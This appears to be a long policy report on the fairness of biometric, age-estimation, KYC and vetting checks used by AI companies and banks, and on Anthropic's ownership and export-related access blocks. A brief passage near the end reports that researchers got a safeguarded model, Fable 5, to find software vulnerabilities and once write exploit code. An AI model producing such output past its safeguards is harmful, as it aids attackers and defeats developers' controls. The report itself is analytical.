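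A stricter threshold increases false refusals and reduces false acceptances, but a better product can reduce both. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test of 18 liveness products. One accepted no fakes but refused about 6% of genuine users. Another, made by Paravision, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of fakes. Twelve of the products were passive, meaning the user doesn't have to do anything for the camera. Eight of those met the department's minimum standard for letting genuine users through, but only one met it for stopping fakes. A buyer therefore needs both rates to judge a product.

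In face matching, a single threshold can protect some people better than others. A company might set it so that 1 impostor in 10,000 gets through, but impostors who resemble the document's owner get through more often. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median product made 11 times as many errors when the impostor and the owner were demographically similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *FRTE Demographics* that false match rates vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, for instance because the developer trained the software on too few faces from one group. False refusals depend much more on how the photo is taken, for example with too little light on a dark-skinned face or with the camera at the wrong height for a very tall person.

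So a company that raises the threshold to protect a group from impostors will also refuse more of that group's genuine members, starting with those whose photos are poor. Helping people take better photos would reduce refusals without admitting more impostors.

### How much products differ

The best face-matching software now makes very few mistakes. In another part of the Homeland Security test, 1,632 volunteers tried 16 products. Five met all the department's goals, while three failed to match people to their own documents more than half the time (Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*). Differences between racial groups can be smaller than the differences between products. In the department's 2024 test, the median error rate on controlled photos was highest for Black participants, at only 0.35% (Biometric Update's *DHS selfie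 biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*).

Complete identity checks do much worse. Even the best product in the General Services Administration's study wrongly refused 10.5% of participants. The five products averaged about 22%, though none had a rate close to that. Since good matching software fails less than 1% of the time, most of these refusals probably came from other steps, such as photographing the document. This inference is uncertain because participants in the study used their own phones at home, while the volunteers in the Homeland Security test went to a laboratory. The General Services Administration told Nextgov/FCW that its final report would analyse every step (*GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech*, 2024). A company choosing a vendor should ask for the same breakdown.

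The product that unusually often refused Black participants and people with the darkest skin had an overall refusal rate of 15.8%. Fatima and colleagues calculated that chance could explain a rate of up to 21.3% in any one group, and the rates for both of these groups were higher. Three other products had refusal rates for the darkest-skinned participants that were close to their own upper limits. That group included only 576 people, so the study could have missed real disparities in those three products.

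One possible cause is software that fails to find a face in the picture. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two travel kiosks on 624 volunteers. After allowing for other factors, they estimated that one kiosk failed to capture 0.28% of people with the lightest skin and 24.34% of people with the darkest. It also failed more often with older people and people who wore glasses or a head covering. The other kiosk had less than a twentieth as many failures. The researchers traced the problem to an old, free face detector that programmers still download widely. A newer detector did much better on the same kind of images.

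This kind of disparity takes little effort to fix but is easy to overlook. The old detector worked well on carefully posed photos, so a test on passport pictures would have missed the problem. Measured skin lightness explained the failures better than race did. An assessor who compares only racial groups may therefore underestimate such a gap, since each group includes people with a range of skin tones.

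The clearest disparity in liveness detection is by age. Active products ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. In an earlier Homeland Security test with 660 people, they wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. Passive products performed consistently across demographic groups (Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo*). Choosing a passive product could remove most of the age gap, provided it also stops fakes.

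Some government tests find no failures, but a product can get that result and still fail some users. In the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*, the country's online identity check recognised every genuine selfie from 148 volunteers as live. That is encouraging, but a product with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. In a group of only 30 volunteers, a product with a failure rate of nearly 10% would have the same chance of showing no failures.

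### Estimating age from a face

The largest public test of facial age estimation is NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024). It used about 11 million official photographs, such as visa pictures and mugshots, and had covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. On immigration office photos of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

Errors of that size make it unsafe to admit everyone who looks 18 or older. Companies can instead set a "challenge age", such as 25, and require anyone who looks younger to prove their age another way, usually with a document. The table gives results for two algorithms when the legal limit is 18. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the youngest, and the figures for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally. A perfect algorithm would pass no minors, but it would still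 challenge every adult younger than the challenge age.

| Challenge age | Minors passed, Regula | Minors passed, Yoti | Adults challenged, Regula | Adults challenged, Yoti | Adults a perfect algorithm would challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 19.0% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% | 21.6% | 24.1% |

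Regula's algorithm challenges almost the same share of adults as a perfect one would. Most of the burden on adults therefore comes from the safety margin, and it falls on people in their late teens and twenties. More accurate software would help them only if the company then lowered the challenge age. If the challenge age is 25, a 19-year-old can expect to need a document however accurate the algorithm is.

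The same person can also get different results on different days. NIST tested age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. Even the most consistent algorithms' errors varied by about two years from photo to photo. Allowing a second attempt may therefore help an adult near the challenge age who failed the first, but it may also let a minor pass.

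NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and does not try to measure skin tone from photographs. The next table shows how often four algorithms judged 17-year-olds to be 25 or older. Some figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
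| Regula | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics | 17% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Neurotechnology | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

The pattern varies by product. Innovatrics' algorithm passed East African girls far more often than any other group in the table, while Neurotechnology's did worst with East Asian boys. A claim that age estimation is biased against some group may therefore be true of one product but not another.

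These figures count minors whom the software passed, not adults whom it refused. If an algorithm overestimates the ages of East African women and girls, more girls pass as adults, but fewer women are mistaken for minors. If its estimates are just less precise for them, both errors become more common. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports an average error of 1.8 years for East European men and 3.3 years for East African women, but these averages don't separate overestimates from underestimates.

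Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the newest algorithms had smaller errors and smaller gaps between groups. One from Onfido wrongly classed 6.0% of adult women and 12.8% of adult men as too young. Those rates were among the lowest so far, but the algorithm still misjudged men about twice as often as women. An assessor should ask for such figures by region and skin tone as well as sex.

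### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system considers conversation topics, times of use, the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and how it is used over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The prediction can override the date of birth a user has given, and it can change, so an adult may suddenly lose the full version after months of use.

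When OpenAI judges that an account belongs to a minor, ChatGPT limits some features, as well as graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content about extreme dieting and beauty standards. These limits affect a crime novelist much more than someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets. OpenAI also stops showing advertisements, which some adults might see as a benefit.

When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or lacks information, it errs on the side of caution and applies the teenage version. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors. A threshold that requires strong evidence that a user is a minor might catch 70 of them and misjudge 18 adults. A more cautious threshold might catch 90 minors and misjudge 90 adults, so half of the people given the teenage version would be adults. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate, for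 all users or for any group.

The evidence of mistakes is anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported soon after the launch that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teenage version. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers might be responsible. Complaints on social media show that the errors occur but not how often, and they come from people who noticed the change and knew where to complain.

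Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers can restore full access through Persona, which also checks identity documents for Anthropic. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It accepts residency permits and work authorisation cards, which helps some immigrants. OpenAI promises that adults who lose the full version because of a new age prediction can verify at any time. But it also says that verification is not available for every account, so an adult whom it treated as a teenager from the start may have no immediate way to correct the mistake.

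### Whom behaviour is likely to misjudge

Without published error rates by group, an assessor can at best ask which adults resemble teenagers in the signals OpenAI uses. The answers below are inferences, and testing could show that some are wrong.

- **Topics**: Adults who are finishing school late, learning a language or helping a child with homework may ask the same questions as pupils. People with little schooling and recent immigrants are probably more common among them. Some adults with intellectual disabilities may also share interests with much younger people.
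- **Times of use**: A cleaner who works during school hours and uses ChatGPT in the evening may have the same daily pattern as a pupil.
- **Age of the account**: A new account gives OpenAI little to go on, and its policy is to choose the teenage version when information is missing. This affects anyone who has only recently got a phone or an internet connection, including some elderly people.
- **Shared use**: If a mother and her son use one account because the family has one computer, the son's questions may determine how ChatGPT treats her. This is more likely in poorer households.

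Students and other young adults probably face the greatest risk of being mistaken for minors, since their lives are most like those of older teenagers. Some minors will also look like adults in the data. A sixteen-year-old who works night shifts and asks about rent may miss protections that a classmate receives.

OpenAI could check its age estimates without asking about anyone's race. It could count how many users prove they are adults after it moves them to the teenage version, and compare the counts by country, language and age of account. This would undercount wrongly moved adults, because some never verify their age. Testing the system on volunteers of known age would give better figures and also show how many minors it misses.

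### Disabled and transgender users

The General Services Administration's study analysed results by age, gender, race and skin tone, and NIST's age estimation report compares ages, sexes and regions of birth. Neither analyses results by disability, so the risks for disabled people mostly have to be inferred from what each check requires. A blind person may struggle to centre her face in the frame. Someone with a tremor may take blurred photos, and someone with paralysis may be unable to turn his head for an active liveness check. Matching or age estimation may be less accurate for people with facial differences, including those that come with Down's syndrome, if the developer trained the software on few such faces.

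An alternative that uses no camera would help many of these people. OpenAI's help page says that a user who cannot take a selfie can use a government ID, but also that Persona compares the photo on the ID with a selfie. An assessor should have a disabled tester try the ID option, because the page doesn't make clear whether it avoids the camera.

The evidence on transgender people is equally limited. Fatima and her co-authors let participants give their gender as "Other", but too few did so to analyse. Age-estimation algorithms often make different errors for men and women, and the average errors for each group don't show how accurate the algorithms are for a face that is changing with hormone treatment. People, and perhaps software, may mistake a trans man in his twenties who has recently started testosterone for a teenage boy. But an age check that needs only a selfie reveals no former name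 or sex marker, so some transgender adults may prefer it to a document check even if it makes more mistakes.

### The case for checking age

Asking for a date of birth does not stop a child who is willing to lie. OpenAI says its restrictions reflect research on how teenagers differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses and responding to their peers. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It also has legal reasons for caution. It faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026), though lawsuits do not show how often chatbots harm minors.

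Predicting age from behaviour has a clear advantage over asking everyone for proof, because most adults never have to show a face or a document. The argument for it is strongest if the system finds most minors and the restrictions then protect them. To support the claim that its system finds most minors, OpenAI could publish the share it misses.

Legislators are making age checks harder to avoid. By the time of NIST's 2024 report, at least seven US states had passed age-verification laws for social media or adult websites. Chatbot laws vary more. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, as enacted, gives companies extra duties when they know a user is a minor, but does not itself require an age check. New York's law does not accept self-declaration as proof of adulthood, so adults there will need to pass some kind of check before using the features the law forbids to minors. The state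 attorney general's rules may determine whether predicting a user's age from behaviour is enough.

### What a misjudged adult has to give up

If OpenAI mistakes an adult subscriber for a minor, that person has to send a selfie or passport to get the service that other adults get for the same subscription alone. One user quoted by TechRadar said that if asked for a selfie, "I'll cancel my subscription and delete my account".

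An assessor should compare how often each group has to verify, as well as final pass rates. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 4% of adults in one group and 10% in another, and all of them verified. Both groups would end up with full access, so final pass rates would show no disparity, even though members of the second group had to hand over their faces or documents two and a half times as often. OpenAI can reply that verification is optional, that the account still works without it, and that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI itself receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. These safeguards reduce the burden of verifying, but the second group would still face it more often.

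Checking every adult would remove this inequality, but it would require collecting far more data, including from people who now give none. It would also shut out more people who cannot pass the check. Privacy can justify checking only some adults, but a company that does this has a stronger duty to find out whom it flags by mistake.

Errors can also accumulate. A 20-year-old student may seem like a teenager from her questions and then look too young in her selfie, so she needs a document to prove her age. Both kinds of age estimate are most likely to misjudge young adults, who are also less likely than older adults to have a driving licence.

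## How to judge know-your-customer checks and professional vetting

Document and face checks are meant to establish who a person is. A know-your-customer check also covers whether that person is safe to do business with, so someone can prove her identity and still fail. Banks have run these checks for decades, and AI companies have begun to use similar ones for their most powerful tools. Most of the evidence on whom these checks exclude comes from banking, where the rules and incentives are different.

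### What banks do

Banks check clients before opening an account and keep checking them afterwards, as *KYChain* (2020), a paper on sharing customer records between banks, explains. In practice, these checks have five steps, and each can exclude different people.

| Step | What the bank does | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Collects a name, date of birth, address and usually a document | People without a document or a fixed address |
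| Verification | Compares these details with a credit file or other records | Young people, recent immigrants, people who have never borrowed |
| Sanctions screening | Compares the name with government lists of people it may not serve | People who share a name with someone on a list |
| Risk rating | Scores the customer by country, occupation and business, and investigates high scorers further | Migrants, charities in war zones, businesses that take cash |
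| Monitoring | Looks for transactions that do not fit the customer's profile | People with irregular incomes or relatives abroad |

The first step raises the same problems as any demand for identity documents. Someone who passed every earlier step can still lose their account at the last one, so an assessor should count closed accounts as well as refused applications.

### Questions drawn from credit files

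A bank may verify a new customer's identity by asking questions that only she should be able to answer, such as which of four lenders holds her car loan. The questions come from her credit file, a credit bureau's record of her loans and payments. Someone without a file cannot be verified this way, and someone whose file has few entries may be asked about an account she closed years ago.

In *Data Point*, a report for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015) compared the number of credit records in each census tract with the number of adults living there. They estimated that 26 million US adults, or 11%, had no credit record in 2010. Another 19 million had a record too sparse or too old to produce a credit score.

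| Group, 2010 (original estimates) | No record | Record without a score | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| White | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| Low-income neighbourhoods | almost 30% | 15% | about 45% |
| Upper-income neighbourhoods | 4% | 5% | 9% |

Ten years later, the CFPB corrected the total in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025). The original sample had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Including them cut the number of adults with no record in 2010 to 13.5 million, or 5.8%, and raised the number with an unscored record to 29.7 million. By 2020, only 7.0 million adults, or 2.7%, had no record. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives the same 7 million figure and adds 25 million people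 with thin files.

The correction includes no new breakdown by race or income. The old breakdown cannot be right, because the corrected national figure of 5.8% is lower than the original figure for any of the four main racial groups. The last column of the table is probably more reliable, because the mistake mainly put people in the wrong category of the two. The share of all adults in either category fell only from 19.3% to 18.5%.

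If a check refused everyone in either category, then on the 2010 figures it would pass 72% of Black adults and 84% of white adults, a ratio of 0.86, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio between low-income and upper-income neighbourhoods would be about 0.60, which breaks the rule. A real quiz would refuse fewer people, because an old file can still supply questions. The share of adults in either category had also fallen to 12.5% by 2020.

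The quiz also gives less protection than it once did, because stolen personal data can help an impostor answer the questions. In 2017, hackers stole such data on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus. A well-prepared thief can therefore pass a quiz that a real customer with little credit history might fail.

### Common names on sanctions lists

American companies may not deal with people on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which includes terrorists, drug traffickers and officials of hostile governments. Screening software looks for customers whose names resemble those on the list. Many Arabic, Russian and Chinese names can be written more than one way in Latin letters, so the software has to accept variant spellings. Each variant it accepts makes it harder for a listed person to evade screening, but also flags more innocent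 people.

Suppose 500 of a company's customers share a name with one man on the list. At most one of them is that man, so at least 499 of the matches are false. False matches like these burden people whose names are common in the communities that listed people come from.

The Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows the harm a false match can cause. A California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit report had flagged him as a possible match. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 of them. These figures cover one company over a few months and don't show the ethnicity of the people affected.

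Comparing dates of birth would remove most false matches. An AI company that has checked someone's passport has their date of birth, so it has little excuse for refusing them on a name match alone. An assessor can test the screening software by entering common names of different origins with invented dates of birth and counting the matches.

### Why banks drop whole classes of customers

Sometimes a bank excludes people without checking them. Suppose it earns $100 a year from a small account and an ordinary check costs $10. A customer with a high risk rating needs a manual review that costs $300 a year, so the bank loses $200 on her even if she is honest. It can avoid the loss by closing all accounts of that kind, which is called de-risking. Fines for serving money launderers strengthen the incentive, since turning away an honest customer usually costs a bank very little.

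In 2013, the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of most of the money-transfer companies it served. One of them was Dahabshiil, which many Somali migrants used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, but not all of the smaller companies could afford a lawsuit. The migrants had not failed any check and were not the bank's customers.

A refusal rate among applicants would miss customers who are excluded before they can apply. An assessor should therefore ask which classes of customer a company will not consider, and whether it excludes them because of the danger they pose or the cost of checking them.

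AI companies don't have banks' legal duty to investigate their customers, but the cost of checks can create a similar problem. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, which an hour or two of expert review could use up, while a business customer with thousands of seats easily covers the cost. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending KYC to companies that rent out computing power. It would avoid much of this problem by requiring detailed checks only on customers who use enough computing power to train very capable models, so most small customers would never face them.

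### What OpenAI asks of security researchers

OpenAI launched Daybreak in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that vetting reduces the burden on good-faith users, because a model that refuses every request an attacker might make also hinders legitimate work.

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and needs:

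- an eligible paid plan;
- a government ID and a successful KYC check, which Persona carries out;
- a device and account that raise no suspicion; and
- Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical security key.

The key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. It must meet the FIDO2 standard, and a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, existing members had until 1 September 2026 to comply. OpenAI's current help page gives 1 October 2026, so the company seems to have allowed another month.

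The key has a clear safety purpose, because anyone who took over a vetted account would also get its extra capabilities. It is a small expense for an established professional. But applicants must have the paid plan and the key before they can start the identity check, so they pay before they know whether OpenAI will approve them. That is a bigger financial risk for a student in Nairobi than for a consultant in London.

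Organisations go through a separate process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's own eligibility and suitability checks. Employees benefit from their employer's status even when they have the same individual approval as a freelancer. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, a Daybreak Blue user gets fewer refusals if her workspace has Red approval, and the standard refusals if it doesn't.

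The first participants OpenAI named were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, of which eight are banks or investment firms, such as JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and the rest are technology and security companies. The list is weak evidence about who gets access, because a company announcing a programme has reason to choose famous names. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for security work, partly to help teams with fewer resources, but it looks for teams with a proven record, which helps established small teams more than newcomers.

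### Whether objective checks prevent arbitrary decisions

OpenAI wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets defensive tools and relies on strong know-your-customer checks and identity verification instead, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. An identity check can be objective, in that it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the applicant, and still have a disparate impact. OpenAI also weighs each applicant's intended use, risk and value to the security community, which requires judgement.

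Applicants also cannot check how OpenAI applied its criteria. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. It says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions but does not name them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed explanation could help an attacker pass next time. But naming the excluded regions, or telling an applicant that her document was unreadable, would give an attacker little help.

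Users' complaints show how hard it is to learn the cause of a refusal. *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post by Alenezi on OpenAI's forum, describes a certified security researcher working with a Saudi programme that pays people to find flaws. The researcher had failed verification about ten times, using a national ID and a passport, and wondered whether OpenAI was excluding the region. A user in South Korea replied that OpenAI's system now blocked their account before any document check could start. That user had already made more than 100 failed attempts to photograph an ID, which might explain the block.

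After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also withdrew access from the affected Blue users and told them to reapply under the current rules. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them reports losing access after more than a month, reapplying as instructed and being found ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. Such posts don't show how common these failures are or which groups they affect, but false refusals are more serious when the process has no way to correct a known error.

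### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI at first limited GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for biology and drug research, to qualified enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment. In September 2026, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

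OpenAI now offers two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two ways to apply, either through an organisation with a business agreement or, for academic labs at American universities, through a separate plan with some free seats. The head of the lab applies. A lab in Lagos can apply only through an organisation with a business agreement, and a biologist working alone cannot apply.

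*Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (April 2026), by the Pakistani advocacy group Digital Rights Foundation, asks who decides which users are legitimate and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. The September expansion partly answers the second question, but it does not help people without an institution, and the requirement for strong internal controls may still favour organisations that can afford compliance staff.

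People without access to GPT-Rosalind still get some of the benefits. Anyone can use OpenAI's life sciences plugin, which connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. At launch, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, then an ordinary OpenAI model, on only 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. However, that comparison is several models old and does not measure how often the ordinary models refuse biology questions.

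### Institutions that vouch for scientists

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a more detailed, three-tier system for biological AI, modelled on banks' defenses against money laundering. They argue that software cannot reliably detect whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so developers should put more effort into knowing who is designing it.

1. **Institutional gatekeeping.** A researcher applies through her university, company or laboratory, which confirms her identity, role and purpose. The developer decides which institutions to trust, for example by asking whether they have a biosafety committee. It also refuses anyone on certain government lists, including the sanctions list, or with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.
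2. **Output screening.** Software compares the sequences a user generates with known pathogens and flags close matches. A vaccine researcher who produces something like an influenza protein can continue after a review. Someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would face more questions.
3. **Behavioural monitoring.** The developer looks for patterns over time that do not fit the stated research. A person must review the case before the developer suspends anyone.

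Independent researchers can get access if an institution sponsors them, but institutions have little reason to do so. Vetting an outsider takes staff time, and if she misuses the model, the sponsor's standing suffers. Repeated problems could cause everyone at the institution to lose access. The same incentives lead banks to drop risky customers. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, although the institution may just have no one to do the vetting.

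The proposal would also make mistakes harder to escape. Developers would share lists of people and institutions that had lost access, to stop misusers from moving to another platform. An innocent researcher on such a list could lose access to every major tool at once. The paper leaves appeals and review times to each developer, but a shared list needs an appeals process that binds all the developers using it.

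One defense of limiting access to people at institutions is that outsiders have little need for tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen. Most biological designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration. This is a good reason to think the burden on outsiders is small, but lacking a laboratory also makes them less dangerous, though they might still pass a harmful design to someone who has one.

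Affiliation is an imperfect sign of good intentions, too. The US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that insiders are hard to detect and that a hostile state could set up a front institution. They expect the system to work best against lone actors.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes a more flexible scheme. It sets stricter checks for more dangerous tools and requires less of people who use a tool through an API, which lets them send requests to a model without downloading it.

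| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

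A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments might be at level 4.

To download a level 2 tool, a user might need only an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of her affiliation. At level 3, the developer would also call her or check her ID, and look for publications, conference appearances or other links to science. At level 4, it would check the project itself, for example by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague. These are examples, and developers can accept other evidence.

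The framework's two main principles are equal access for legitimate users and matching restrictions to risk. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. They recommend transparent and consistent criteria that allow for different circumstances, and they report proposals for human review and free or cheap access. They also favour APIs because researchers then need less technical skill and don't need their own powerful computers.

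This approach differs most from OpenAI's reliance on standard identity checks in its use of human review. A reviewer can recognise that a new laboratory in Ghana is genuine despite its poor website, but may also trust a familiar university too readily. A developer could measure this bias by giving reviewers applications that are identical except for the institution's name and comparing their decisions.

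Some barriers would remain under the framework. One expert told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Small developers may also lack the staff to judge unusual cases, and their cheapest option is to accept only institutional email addresses. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would vet users for many tools.

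### Affiliation compared with a blunter restriction

Vetting by affiliation has a strong defense if the alternative is to withhold a tool from everyone. Suppose 1,000 researchers at large institutions and 1,000 independent researchers have a legitimate use for it. Withholding it would exclude all 2,000. Vetting might admit 900 of the first group and 200 of the second, giving 1,100 people access, but the pass rates would differ by 70 percentage points.

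The independent researchers might still object, because the 800 whom the developer refuses could be worse off than under a ban if they compete with the others for contracts. But users of the tool may also repair software or develop vaccines, which would benefit everyone, including those 800. A ban that produced equality by giving up these benefits would be hard to defend.

Comparing affiliation checks with a ban does not show that affiliation is the right thing to check. Another form of vetting might admit 850 of the first group and 600 of the second without more misuse. This seems plausible in computer security, because many people work alone and can show a record of flaws they have found and responsibly reported. OpenAI already lets individuals into Blue, so its decision to keep them out of Red needs a reason beyond the general case for vetting. The case for requiring an institution is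 stronger in biology, where useful work more often requires a laboratory and a mistake could be far worse.

The claim that vetting spares most users also depends on how much the developer restricts. It holds for the NTI framework, which leaves low-risk tools open to everyone, but weakens as more ordinary tasks require approval. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a further scheme for organisations that want to use its general-purpose models for biology, so the need for approval already extends beyond specialised models.

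### Data on applicants and refusals

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have applied for Daybreak or GPT-Rosalind, how many it refused, or who they were. The admission targets that Axios reported in April include no refusal rate. The NTI's warning about bias is based on interviews and a workshop with experts, who did not count refusals. The CFPB's figures describe credit records in one country and would matter here only if an AI company's KYC check used such records.

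The claim that AI vetting favours rich institutions is plausible but unmeasured. A company could test it by publishing the number of applications, approvals and refusals, broken down by country, organisation size and whether the applicant applied alone. It could also publish the reasons for refusal and the waiting times. The figures should include people who gave up when they saw they needed a paid plan, a security key or an employer.

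## How to judge blocks by country and nationality

Unlike a know-your-customer check, which examines the person who applies, a regional block refuses people because of where they are, who owns their employer or which passport they hold, regardless of what they have done. An assessor therefore needs to find out how closely the people it refuses match the people who are dangerous.

### Location, ownership and nationality

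Each kind of block uses a different fact as a proxy for danger. Those who block by location assume that a government can compel or assist anyone on its territory. Those who block by ownership assume that a government can compel the companies it controls, including their offices abroad. Those who block by nationality assume that people stay loyal to their country of citizenship, or open to pressure from it, wherever they live.

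Suppose an AI company in another country wants to keep its model away from the government of country X.

| Person | Location block | Ownership block | Nationality block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen of X studying in Canada | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
| A Canadian teaching in X | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| A Singaporean at the Singapore office of a company from X | Admitted | Refused at work | Admitted |
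| A self-employed citizen of X who lives there and opposes its government | Refused | Admitted | Refused |
| A Canadian in Toronto who spies for X | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

The spy is the only person in the table the company wants to stop, and none of the blocks stops him.

Some location blocks have little to do with danger. Anthropic cites legal and regulatory risks, as well as security, as reasons for not supporting some regions. If a company stays out of a country because it cannot comply with local law, the block is not a judgment about the people who live there, and an assessor should not count it as a safety measure.

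### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve China, but it found that Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, it responded by barring companies in which owners from unsupported regions hold a majority stake, directly or indirectly.

Besides the risk that governments will compel these companies to cooperate, Anthropic gave two reasons for the block. The first is that the companies could use Claude to build products for hostile armed forces. The second, which is partly commercial, is that they could use distillation (training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one) and then compete with American and allied firms.

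An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that gives up that much is probably not using security merely as an excuse, although it may also benefit a lot from keeping Claude's outputs from rivals.

Many individuals can still use Claude under the rule. A Chinese citizen who works for a German company in Berlin can use it. A German who works for a Chinese-owned company there cannot use it for work but can still open a personal account, so the business bears most of the loss. That loss could be serious for a small start-up that took Chinese investment years before the rule existed and cannot easily buy out the investor.

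### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

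After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

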